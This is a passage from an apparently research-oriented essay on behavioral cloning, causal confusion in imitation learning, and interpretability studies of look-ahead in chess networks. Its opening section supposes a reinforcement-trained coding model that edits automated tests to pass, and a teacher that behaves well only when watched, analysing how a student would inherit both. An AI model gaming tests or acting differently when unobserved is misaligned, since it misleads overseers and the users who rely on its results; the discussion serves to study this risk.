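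### When the teacher maximizes reward

That condition is reasonable to assume for many human teachers and many disasters, but much less safe to assume for a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", and they want regulators to restrict these agents. But distillation can train an imitator with such an agent as its teacher.

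Suppose a programming model earned rewards by passing automated tests, and learned to edit the tests in 5% of the tasks where it could. A perfect clone would also edit them in 5% of such tasks. A student that edited them in only 0.1% would have an average loss on that choice about 0.15 higher than the clone's, so training would push it to cheat more often.

The argument that training brings the student's conduct close to the teacher's does not depend on the teacher being human. The theorems about the student that asks for help also apply to any teacher on the student's list. Under these theorems, events that are unlikely when the teacher acts remain unlikely when the student acts, but cheating is not unlikely for this teacher. Asking for help does not prevent cheating either, because the teacher may respond by editing the tests.

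The claim that the teacher's conduct is benign does not carry over to a reward maximizer, because it rested on the facts that few humans would accept extinction and most are not ruthless. A record of good behavior offers limited reassurance, since a teacher that behaved well only because its developers were watching would leave the same record as an honest one. A student that predicted such a teacher perfectly would also misbehave in situations where the teacher would think itself unobserved. A student of a superhuman planner might also learn strategies that no human could have shown it, whereas an imitator of humans learns from people who cannot take over the world.

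Developers can change what the student imitates by filtering the record. If they removed 90% of the examples of test editing, the rate would fall from 5% to about 0.5%, and a perfect clone would edit tests at that lower rate. This works only for misconduct that the filter can recognize.

Even an unfiltered student might do less harm than its teacher in a new environment. A teacher that searches for ways to increase its reward could find a loophole that appears nowhere in the record. The student would miss it if it had learned only the loopholes in the record, but might find it too if it had learned to search for them.

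## The view that the student learns correlates of the teacher's choices

A student will reliably act as its teacher would in a new situation only if it responds to the same things as the teacher. If it relies instead on correlates, which accompany the teacher's choices without causing them, it may have only habits that look goal-directed until the correlation breaks.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, imagine two students that learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One sees the windshield and the dashboard, and the other sees the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both students predict the driver's actions well, but on the road the student that can see the dashboard drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the light is on. The light comes on only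 once the car is braking, so this student never starts to brake for a pedestrian.

This is causal confusion. In the recordings, the light predicts well that the driver will keep braking, because a pedestrian who was in the road a moment ago is probably still there. The pedestrian's earlier presence is a confounder, meaning a common cause of the light and the driver's next action, neither of which causes the other. When the student drives, its own braking controls the light, so the light no longer indicates a pedestrian. Switching the light on by hand would expose the mistake, because the student would brake and the driver would not.

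### How more information can make a student worse

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information can do harm by adding the previous action to what the student sees in five simulated tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), hopping on one leg (Hopper), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, where a symbol on the screen showed the previous action. They compared these students with others that had the same network and recordings but not the extra input. The students with the extra input either needed many more recordings to do as well or failed completely. In Pong, they predicted the teacher's actions in unseen recordings better but scored lower when they played.

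A lower cloning loss also went with worse driving in a more realistic simulation by Dequan Wang and others, which de Haan and colleagues cite. A student that saw its car's recent positions predicted the teacher's choices on fresh recordings better than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove little more than half as far as the other student and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though the number of collisions varied widely.

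The proposed remedy is to find out which inputs the teacher uses. A situation with n features has 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, or 16,384 for Hopper's 14 features and over a billion for the 30 numbers that summarized a Pong screen. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to imitate the teacher from random subsets of the features. They then chose a subset by intervention, either letting the student act with various subsets and comparing its total reward, or asking the teacher what to do in situations where the student's actions varied most across subsets. They assumed that each feature raises or lowers a subset's score by a fixed amount, so they did not have to try every subset.

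Choosing students by reward identified the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper after tens of runs. GAIL, a rival method that trains the student against a network trained to tell student from teacher, needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. In Pong and UpNDown, the chosen students performed as well as students that used the same kind of screen summary without the added symbol. Asking the teacher also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, with far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method of asking a teacher about the situations its student gets into. Asking the teacher did not work in the Atari games.

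Both kinds of intervention use information that the recordings lack. De Haan and colleagues also tried a standard statistical test on the recordings alone, checking whether a feature still helps to predict the teacher's action once the previous situation and action are known. In MountainCar each feature helped very little, and the irrelevant one helped slightly more (0.027 bits) than the two real causes (0.013 and 0.019 bits). The test fails because the previous situation and action exactly determine the car's position and speed, which therefore add no information.

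### Students that repeat themselves

The most common form of causal confusion may be that the student repeats the previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, call this the copycat problem. They expect it when the teacher's actions change slowly and the student can work out the previous action from its recent observations.

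Suppose a recording of a driver at a traffic light has 100 moments, and the driver switches from braking to accelerating once, when the light turns green. A copycat student that gives 99% probability to repeating the last action has an average loss of about 0.056. A student that ignores the past and reads the light well enough to give the driver's action 90% probability each time has an average loss of about 0.105. Training therefore favors the copycat over the second student, and learning to read the light perfectly would reduce the copycat's loss by only 0.056. But a copycat that starts out braking and always takes its most likely action will never move. If it samples its actions instead, it will wait 100 moments on average and then accelerate regardless of the light's color.

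Wen and colleagues tested whether students controlling six simulated robots copied their own earlier actions. The students saw the robot's joint positions at the last two moments but not the joint speeds. If a student was copying, its next action should be easier to predict from its earlier actions than the teacher's next action was from the teacher's. This was true for all six robots. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.018 for the student and 0.693 for the teacher. Some students controlling HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, never started moving.

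Even so, students that saw two moments instead of one earned more reward on five of the six robots. To keep this benefit, Wen and colleagues trained a second network to recover the previous action from the student's internal summary of what it saw, and penalized the student when the second network succeeded. The second network also received the current action, so the student had no reason to discard information that the two actions shared. This penalty and a general limit on how much information the summary could hold together raised the average reward on Walker2d, a walking robot, from 592 to 1,296, compared with the teacher's 2,428. The method did not help significantly when the student learned from camera images, and it works only if the designers already know which correlate to suppress.

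### A student that takes its own actions as evidence

A student that repeats the teacher's last action, or brakes because the brake light is on, has learned the wrong rule. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure that remains even when the student predicts its teacher perfectly. It arises when the teacher knows something that the student cannot see.

In one example, a gambling machine has five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The teacher knows which arm is best, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The student has learned all these probabilities from recordings of many machines, but it doesn't know which arm is best on a new machine, so it starts by giving each arm a 20% chance of being the best.

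Suppose the student pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If the teacher had pulled arm 3, the pull would have been evidence that arm 3 is best, since the teacher is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is best. A loss is a third as likely if the arm is best. An ideal predictor that treats the pull as the teacher's would therefore multiply the odds of arm 3 against each other arm by 6 × 1/3 = 2, despite the loss. But the student's pull was only a guess, so the student should update only on the loss.

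| Losses in a row on arm 3 | Belief in arm 3, counting the student's own pulls as evidence | Belief in arm 3, counting only the losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 89% | 0.1% |

Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. When they simulated the machine, one deluded student pulled the same wrong arm in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. Two of the three deluded students they showed settled on a wrong arm. All three students that did not treat their own pulls as evidence came to favor the right one.

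In the corridor with two possible teachers, the student's own random step also made it more confident about which teacher it was predicting. That did no harm, because it wasn't supposed to be either one in particular. But the gambling machine has a best arm, and the student can be wrong about which arm that is. Ortega and colleagues think language models can be deluded in the same way. They imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own statement as evidence about the menu.

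One remedy is to let the student act during training and then tell it what the teacher would have done, so that it learns not to treat its own choices as evidence of what the teacher knew. This requires a teacher who is available during training. If the student departs from a recorded run, the recording does not show what would have happened next, and another recording that begins with the student's action may come from a machine with a different best arm. Ortega and colleagues regarded learning from recordings alone as an open problem in general, and more data of the same kind does not solve it. They expected this mistake to have a negligible effect when the student's observations reveal most of what the teacher knew.

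### Whether the trouble is really causal

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that causal confusion is mostly ordinary distribution shift. In de Haan and colleagues' experiments, the student could see everything that affected the teacher's choice, so no hidden confounder could mislead it. With unlimited data covering every kind of situation, cloning would learn the right policy. On this account, a student relies on the brake light because its data or its network is limited, and the harm comes from early mistakes that lead to further mistakes.

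Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty. Cloning is easy when the student's network can represent the teacher's policy exactly, because enough data will then remove its errors. It is hard when the network cannot do this and the teacher never visits some of the situations that the student gets into. In the intermediate case, the student still makes errors, but the teacher visits every such situation at least occasionally. Suppose a student makes mistakes in 1% of the teacher's situations, and no situation is more than five times as common for the student as for the teacher. Over 100 steps, the guaranteed limit is 5 mistakes, compared with 100 in the general worst case. They propose to reduce the limit from 5 to about 1 by using a simulator to find which recorded situations the student meets most often and giving those more weight in training.

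They also found that plain cloning from 25 recorded runs did well on most of seven standard control tasks. It scored 3,258 on Hopper against the teacher's 3,554, and slightly beat the teacher on HalfCheetah. Its largest shortfall was on Ant, a four-legged robot, where it scored 3,353 against 4,186. They repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and got reasonable results with better training and different networks. In *Imitating, Fast and Slow*, Qi, Abbeel and Grover (2022) gave their students only a few runs, thinned to every twentieth step, and the clones scored 127 on Hopper against a teacher's 3,570. The difference suggests that the amount of data matters a great deal.

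The reply is convincing for the brake light and the copycat at the traffic light. Every time the driver starts or stops braking, the recording contains evidence against both habits, so more recordings provide more evidence. The reply does not cover the gambling machine, where the teacher knows something the student cannot see. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data.

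More data doesn't help either if a correlate never varies. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, trained a pair of simulated robot arms to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, were always in the same places during training. When they removed these cubes, the success rate fell from 89% to 23%.

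More varied training helped, as it did in CoinRun. The student succeeded 91% of the time on the empty table when the training scenes had one to six objects, with each number equally common and the colors and positions varied. When there were always six objects and only their colors and positions varied, it succeeded 34% of the time. Chen and colleagues also adapted the method of learning from random subsets of features and choosing one by reward, which reached 82% without new demonstrations. Their images had 153,600 features, so they could try only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets. A randomly chosen subset gave 48%, so some of the gain probably came from training the student to cope with missing features.

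Larger models pretrained on images and text have the same weakness. *What Matters, When?* (2026) cites evidence that such robot models still react to irrelevant things in view, and describes their visual robustness as unresolved. *Confusion-Aware In-Context-Learning for Vision-Language Models in Robotic Manipulation* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2026) attributes failures to tell similar objects apart mainly to learned shortcuts. Its method first identifies what the model is likely to confuse, and reached an 85.5% success rate on VIMA-Bench, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

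### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest counterexample to the view that a student of recordings can learn only correlations, not causes. Its students learned by behavioral cloning alone, yet could discover causes that were absent from the recordings.

Each episode of the task has five variables, A to E, with a new random set of causal links between them. An action sets one variable to 4 or −4. The teacher first sets each variable once and observes the effect on the others. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and uses the results to choose the best action. In every training episode, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, so a student that had learned only correlates of the teacher's choices would be expected to ignore D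 when the goal was to raise E.

At test time, Lampinen and colleagues made D the strongest influence on E. The student carried out the experiments, identified D's effect on E, and used D to raise E, earning close to the best possible reward. Its network had a separate input and a separate action for each variable, so the design did not make D interchangeable with the others. Simpler rules can also earn some reward, such as repeating whichever experiment gave E its highest value. But the student's choices matched the teacher's planned choices significantly more often than they matched those of any simple rule the experimenters tried.

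In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode, and the teacher experimented only on those. The student learned to do the same for combinations of variables it had never seen marked. Students trained only on systems with linear effects still achieved over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear systems.

For this to work, the recordings had to show a teacher carrying out experiments that were sufficient to reveal the causes, along with the results and how the teacher used them. They also had to cover many different systems. Students generalized well to the new links after training on 1,277 arrangements of causal links, but less well with 428. With 195, they did poorly and began to overfit. The students also had to experiment for themselves at test time. They did much worse when Lampinen and colleagues let them only watch the variables change naturally,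 in both training and testing.

These results are compatible with the gambling machine example because the two teachers start with different knowledge. The gambler knows the best arm from the beginning, so its first pull reveals something the student doesn't know. The experimenter doesn't know the hidden links at first and picks its starting variable at random, so its early actions reveal nothing about them. A student that treats its own actions as the teacher's will not draw false conclusions from them. Recordings of people finding things out may therefore be safer to imitate than recordings of people who already know the answer.

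Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that had learned only to predict text. They gave it four written examples of a game in which the player experiments to find out whether color, shape or texture earns a reward. The model could work out that a feature earned the reward in a new game even if that feature never had in the examples, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The examples also had to show enough experiments. If texture never earned the reward and the player tested it last, a player who stopped after finding the answer never tested texture at all. Given such examples, the model did drastically worse when texture was the answer.

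Lampinen and colleagues expect active training to produce more robust strategies than learning from recordings. Their systems were also small, with few possible actions and no feedback loops between the variables.

### Poor performance and missing goals

Most of these experiments measured reward or success, which are weak evidence of what a student was trying to do. When Chen and colleagues removed the irrelevant cubes, the robot still touched the red cube 87% of the time, down from 99%, but it lifted the cube only 54% of the time and handed it over 23% of the time. The student seems to have lost more of its skill at finishing the task than of its tendency to reach for the right cube. It may have had the goal but misjudged positions without the other cubes as landmarks, or it may have had a habit of reaching toward anything red.

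It is equally unclear whether the deluded gambler is trying to win with a false belief about which arm is best or merely repeating its earlier choices. A student that competently pursued the wrong goal would be a different case, because its skills would still work when the situation changed.

Cases where a model ignores its instructions are better evidence about goals. Some robot models receive a camera image and a written instruction that specifies the outcome to aim for. *CofactVLA* (2026) describes how a prominent object or a familiar layout can override the instruction, so that the robot does what usually goes with the scene. A model that acts the same way when the instructed outcome changes is behaving like the student that had learned to go right wherever the coin was. To correct this, *CofactVLA* proposes asking what the model would do without an instruction, which shows how much of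 its behavior comes from the scene.

An explicit goal can protect a student from misleading correlates. Qi and colleagues used GAIL, which produces both a student and an estimate of the reward that the teacher was seeking. The estimate is normally discarded after training, but they used it to plan. The student proposed several actions, a simulator predicted where each would lead, and the system took the one with the highest estimated reward. When they added the previous action to the observations on Walker2d, the student alone scored 2,052 and the version with planning scored 3,891, compared with 4,585 for the teacher. A clone that developed a similar planner on its own might be protected in the same way, but here the designers supplied both the planner and the simulator.

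The failures of the simulated robots and game players are weak evidence against the view that cloning a planner produces a planner, because most of their teachers were networks trained by reinforcement learning that chose each action directly from what they observed, without planning. The experimenter that Lampinen and colleagues used did plan, and it pursued different goals in different systems. Its student changed its actions when the route to the goal changed, so the student's behavior was goal-directed. The experiment did not examine the student's internal activity, so it is unclear whether the student worked out the consequences of its options or learned a good general rule for interpreting experimental results.

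Training signals other than the recorded actions can also affect what a student pursues. In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the teacher always picked an object that differed from the rest in color, shape and texture at once, so the recordings could not show which difference mattered. Each student also learned to predict written explanations of the choices, which mentioned only one of the three features. In later tests, a different object was unusual in each feature, and students tended to choose the one that was unusual in the feature their explanations had mentioned, such as shape or texture.

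## Whether chess networks trained on search results look ahead

It was unclear from behavior alone whether the student that ran experiments was planning, but researchers have examined the internal activity of several chess networks. Chess suits this work because we know exactly how the teacher searches, and a computer can check which move is right.

In one position from this research, White can move a knight to a square where a pawn will capture it. The capture is Black's only reply, and White's rook then gives checkmate. A network trained on search results picks the knight move in a single forward pass, and the five views differ on how to explain this choice.

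If predicting a planner requires planning, the network should represent the rook move and use it to choose the knight move. On the simulator view, the network predicts what the search would choose, so it should copy the search's mistakes. A network trained on many players should also play differently depending on which player it is predicting. An optimizer with a different goal would also look ahead, but toward something that usually accompanies winning, such as extra material or a safe king. An imitator that does only what its teacher would do should rarely choose a move that the search rejected.

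A student that had learned only correlates would choose the knight move because it usually works in similar positions, without needing to represent the rook move. It would choose badly when the similarity was misleading. Amortization, in which the network stores the results of past searches as rules, doesn't require representing future moves either, but those rules might work in most new positions.

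### How a search becomes a training target

Most of this research concerns Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. Its network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. When the whole program plays, it uses both in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The search visits a move more often if the policy head gives it a high probability or the value head rates the resulting positions highly, and the program plays the move with the most visits.

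Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how these visits become training data. Training divides each move's visits by the total and adjusts the policy head to match the resulting shares. If v(a) is the share of visits that went to move a, the loss in one position is

L = −Σ v(a) log π(a | s).

Suppose the search makes 600 visits: 420 to one move, 150 to another and 30 to a third. The targets are 70%, 25% and 5%. A policy head that gives these moves 50%, 40% and 10% has a loss of about 0.83, and an exact match would give the lowest possible loss, about 0.75. This loss is the same as for cloning a teacher that picks moves at random in proportion to the visits, except that the student is trained on all the probabilities at once, as in distillation. The targets don't include the lines that the search explored.

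In the full system, the network guides a search, the search finds better moves than the network would alone, and the network trains on the results before guiding the next search. *Chessformer* (2026), which describes a network design that Leela uses, calls this distilling the play of "strong search-enabled oracles" back into the model. The teacher is therefore the student plus a search, and it improves as the student does. Game results also influence the data, because the value head learns from them and its predictions direct the search's visits. The loop as a whole is reinforcement learning, even though the policy head only imitates.

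The Leela network that researchers have studied most learned from an earlier model's searches rather than its own, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). The networks in *Chessformer* also learned from a fixed set of games, in which another network had searched 600 positions per move. These students reached almost the same strength whichever network design had produced the games, so the strength of the teacher's search seems to matter far more than the network inside it.

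These networks learn from recorded search results, so their training is close to behavioral cloning. It differs in that the policy head shares the main body of the network with a value head, which learns from the results of games. Some of the internal machinery that the policy head uses may therefore have developed to predict who wins.

### Cloning a separate engine

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained students on the output of an independent teacher, Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in about 530 million positions from 10 million human games, and the students learned from this fixed record. One kind of student learned only which move Stockfish rated best, which is ordinary behavioral cloning. Another learned the chance of winning that Stockfish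 assigned to every legal move, and played the move with the highest predicted chance.

The largest network of the second kind, with 270 million parameters, reached an Elo rating of 2895 against humans in fast online games, which is grandmaster level. (A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should score about 64%.) Against other programs it was rated 2299, compared with 2713 for its teacher, Stockfish. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network could not have memorized most of the answers.

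Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a good approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm can be distilled into a network. Their results show that a network can approximate the algorithm's outputs, but not whether it looks ahead to do so, since it could produce similar outputs by amortization. The student also learned from Stockfish's ratings of every rejected move, which gave it far more information than Stockfish's choices alone.

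In a smaller experiment, a plain clone matched its teacher's moves much less often than a network that also predicted what would follow. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained networks of about 7 million parameters on 10,000 games labeled by Stockfish. A network that learned only Stockfish's move agreed with it in 22.1% of test positions. Another network also learned to predict the next few moves and the positions they led to. It refined the whole prediction over 20 steps before moving, and agreed with Stockfish 41.3% of the time. With ten times as many games, the two rates rose to 36.6% and 48.7%.

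The extra training data alone did not produce the improvement. An ordinary transformer trained on the same future moves and positions, but without the repeated refinement, reached only 27.4%. Look-ahead could therefore improve small clones considerably, but they had not developed it on their own and seem to have needed more computation per move to benefit from it. A network fifteen times larger, with much stronger training, might not need these additions.

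### Future moves inside the network

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, without its external search. Its rating on the chess site Lichess is over 2600 when it uses one forward pass per move. The network keeps a separate set of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and a move's final score depends only on the activations for the squares where the piece starts and lands. This suggested that if the network looked ahead to a future move, it might store information about that move in the activations for its starting and landing squares.

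They did not expect look-ahead in every position, so they selected positions likely to need it. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three plies. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve and every puzzle that the main network got wrong, which left about 22,500. Below, "third move" means the third ply, the player's next move after the opponent's reply. In the knight sacrifice, it is the rook's checkmate.

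Their main method was activation patching, which tests whether the network relies on the information stored in a particular place:

1. Take a puzzle and make a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoils the winning move.
2. Run the network on both boards and record the activations.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
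4. Measure how much less the network favors the winning move.

An alteration that affected everything would reveal nothing specific, so Jenner and colleagues generated many random alterations and kept those that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. A simple rule of thumb would miss the importance of these alterations.

They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of a move's probability divided by the probability of all other moves. In the tenth layer, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the winning first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They also patched the other squares, except the altered one and the first move's landing square. Patching the most important of these in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50%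 to about 37%. The network relied on information at a square that mattered only because of a move it had not yet made.

That information has to reach the first move's square to affect the choice. Transformers move information between positions through components called attention heads, and this network has 360 of them. One head in the twelfth layer often carried information from the third move's landing square to the first move's, which Jenner and colleagues describe as moving it "backward in time". Cutting this connection reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, and typically did much more damage than cutting all of the head's other 4,095 connections between squares together.

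Other heads seemed to compute the consequences of the third move. The researchers found 78 heads that connected squares a knight, bishop or rook's move apart. When the third move was by a rook, for example, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of its landing square, to stop the network from computing what the rook would attack from there. Blocking the heads for the piece that made the third move reduced the log odds of the right move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles whose best line continued beyond that move. Blocking the heads for a different type of piece had little effect.

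A probe trained to predict the third move from the network's activations, given the first move, identified the landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was right only 15% of the time on a network with random weights. The patching and blocking experiments show that the network also uses this information.

The network looks ahead in the sense used here, because it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. This is also evidence against the simplest form of the amortization account, in which stored rules lead directly from the present position to a move. Stored knowledge may still contribute much to the choice, for example by making the rook move a candidate.

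The selection of puzzles limits how far the results generalize. In 83% of the puzzles used, compared with 47% of the original collection, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play in each position, so they did not show that the network compares lines, as search requires.

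### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network with longer puzzles. In most types of puzzle, the square where the fifth move landed also affected the network's choice of move. The attention head that carried information back from the third move also carried it back from the fifth. A probe predicted the seventh move from the network's activations with low accuracy, though better than chance, and Cruz thinks this is near the limit of how far ahead the network looks.

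The mechanism also depended on the kind of position. The head in the twelfth layer mattered most when the line ended in checkmate, while another head in that layer was more active in other long lines. Patterns of capture and recapture that activated a head at the start of a line activated it again later. This suggests that the network can reuse a method at several depths, but the method is less uniform than a search program that applies the same steps to every position.

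The success rate of a newer and stronger Leela network also declines gradually with depth. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested the network on forced checkmates. It solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer puzzles give it more chances to go wrong, but that explains only part of the decline. After the right first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If the remaining puzzles are of typical difficulty, we can estimate how often the network finds the first move by dividing its success rate at each length by its rate for mates one move shorter. This gives about 94% for mates in three, 83% for mates in four and 75% for mates in five.

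Cruz also tested whether the network compares lines, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, each with its own follow-up. The network gave each first move a probability of around one half. Patching the landing square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. The network was therefore using later moves from both lines.

This is evidence of a very simple kind of search. A network's move probabilities must add up to 100%, so anything that lowers the probability of one move raises the others. The network could assess each line separately and compare them only when it turns its scores into probabilities. MCTS does more, because it uses what it finds in one line to choose which lines to explore next.

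Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that the newer Leela network keeps its candidate moves largely separate. They approximated the network's layers with components that split its activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then suppressed features one at a time to find the 100 that most affected each candidate move. The sets for the network's top two moves overlapped by an average of 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, while 0.17% would be expected for random sets. When the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was only 1.63%.

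Features also mainly affected other features for the same move. In those confident positions, suppressing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but those for the rival move by only 1.8%. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning and connect it to the network's design, which calculates each move's score from that move's starting and landing squares.

So the network seems to follow a few promising lines in parallel and compare the results at the end. The earlier arithmetic about a network's limited space allowed for this kind of student. This behavior meets the minimal definition of search, although the direct evidence comes from a small set of puzzles in which the network was already undecided. Cruz accepts that these experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

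### When the network finds the right move and plays another

A network can look ahead successfully and still choose a bad move. Sandmann and colleagues found this with the logit lens, which shows the move a network would play if its calculation stopped early. They removed everything the later layers add and passed the unfinished activations through the policy head. In the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, stopping after twelve of the fifteen layers produced a player rated 1,117, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

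In many puzzles, a middle layer had the right answer but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using selection rules like those of Jenner and colleagues. They also kept only puzzles in which the network, given the first move, confidently played the rest of the winning line. About 46% of the lines ended in checkmate, and roughly half of those checkmates took two moves.

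The network's look-ahead mechanism was active in these positions. The third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In a subset where patching had confirmed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer, cutting the single backward connection removed that move from first place 29.9% of the time. At least some of the forgotten answers therefore depended on look-ahead and were not lucky guesses made before the network had finished computing.

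A preference for safe play seems to have overridden them. The right line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced a forcing move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues measured how each layer's preferred moves would affect king safety and threats, and found that the late layers increasingly favored safety. They then steered the network by adding a fixed pattern to its activations. Steering it to respond less to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

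The steering result shows that a bias toward safe moves made the network miss many wins, but it does not prove that every recovered answer came from suppressed look-ahead. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same change also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had previously solved. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so a bolder network will solve more of them for several reasons, not only look-ahead.

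The teacher did not show this preference on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on them, it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. Training on these positions would have corrected the network, but they had probably never come up. Safe moves are usually right in ordinary games, and the network favored them in these puzzles too, where they were wrong.

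The forgotten puzzles are therefore evidence against the idea that the student simply simulates the search, and against the expectation that it will behave like its teacher in unfamiliar positions. They fit the correlate view better, although the student also had a working look-ahead mechanism. Training had produced both the correlates and this mechanism, and nothing ensured that the student would output the better answer.

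The network had probably not come to optimize for safety over winning. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, its value head gave a higher chance of winning after the right move than after the move the network chose. The policy head was not consistently choosing the move that the same network rated best, whether by safety or by anything else.

Lin and colleagues describe a position in which White could give checkmate immediately with the queen, but the newer Leela network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. When the researchers removed a white pawn that had no bearing on the checkmate, the queen move's probability rose to 91.7%. Suppressing a single feature that detected the pawn had almost the same effect. They traced the error to the network giving too much weight to defense. The network solves 99.9% of mates in one, so such failures are rare, but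 a program that always examined the result of each legal move would never make them.

### Unfamiliar boards and new rules

If a student's choices depend on the outcomes they lead to, it should still play well when the route to winning changes. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran such a test on a pure behavioral clone, a network of about 270 million parameters that learned only Stockfish's chosen moves from Ruoss and colleagues' data. They removed from the training data every position that could arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens, then tested the network on those positions and stranger ones.

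| Positions | Legal moves | Moves matching Stockfish's first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks for White | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The student learned the rules for moving pieces well enough to apply them in almost any position, which a lookup table could not do. It also solved puzzles with unfamiliar pieces nearly as well as ordinary puzzles. The low score on shuffled starting positions is partly an artifact of how many good moves an opening position has. The student's choice there was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. On the boards crowded with knights, the student could still find legal moves, but its choice was among the top ten only 13.8% of the time.

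Whole games of Chess960 are a better test of goal pursuit, because the pieces start in a different order but the goal and the rules of movement stay the same. In ordinary chess, the student was rated 115 points above a weakened version of Stockfish. In Chess960, it was rated 124 points below the same opponent, even though a strong engine had played the first ten moves for both sides. Stockfish searched the same way in both games, but the student had relied partly on patterns that no longer applied. Against people and programs on Lichess, the student's ratings in the two games were about equal, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also depend on familiar patterns and lose strength in Chess960.

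The student also played Horde, a game in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of White's pieces. It finished last in a tournament against engines built for such variants, although it won 76 of its 250 games as Black. Those wins do not show that it had adopted the new goal, since capturing pieces usually helps in ordinary chess too. Its defeats are also weak evidence that it had no goal, because a student that had perfectly acquired its teacher's goal would have had the same difficulty. Ordinary Stockfish cannot play Horde either, since it searches for a checkmate that Black can never deliver.

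### What rewards for winning add

If imitation leaves a network without the goal of winning, training it directly on game results might change its play considerably. Miłosz and colleagues tried this with the newer Leela network. They point out that imitating a search is poor preparation for playing without one, because the visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search, and because the recorded games contain positions reached with the help of search. Their networks played against themselves without searching and learned from the results for about 2,000 training steps. In the main version, a penalty kept the network from abandoning moves that the original had rated highly.

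The improvement was small. In the main version, accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81%. The highest-rated version gained about 17 Elo points, enough to score about 52% against the original.

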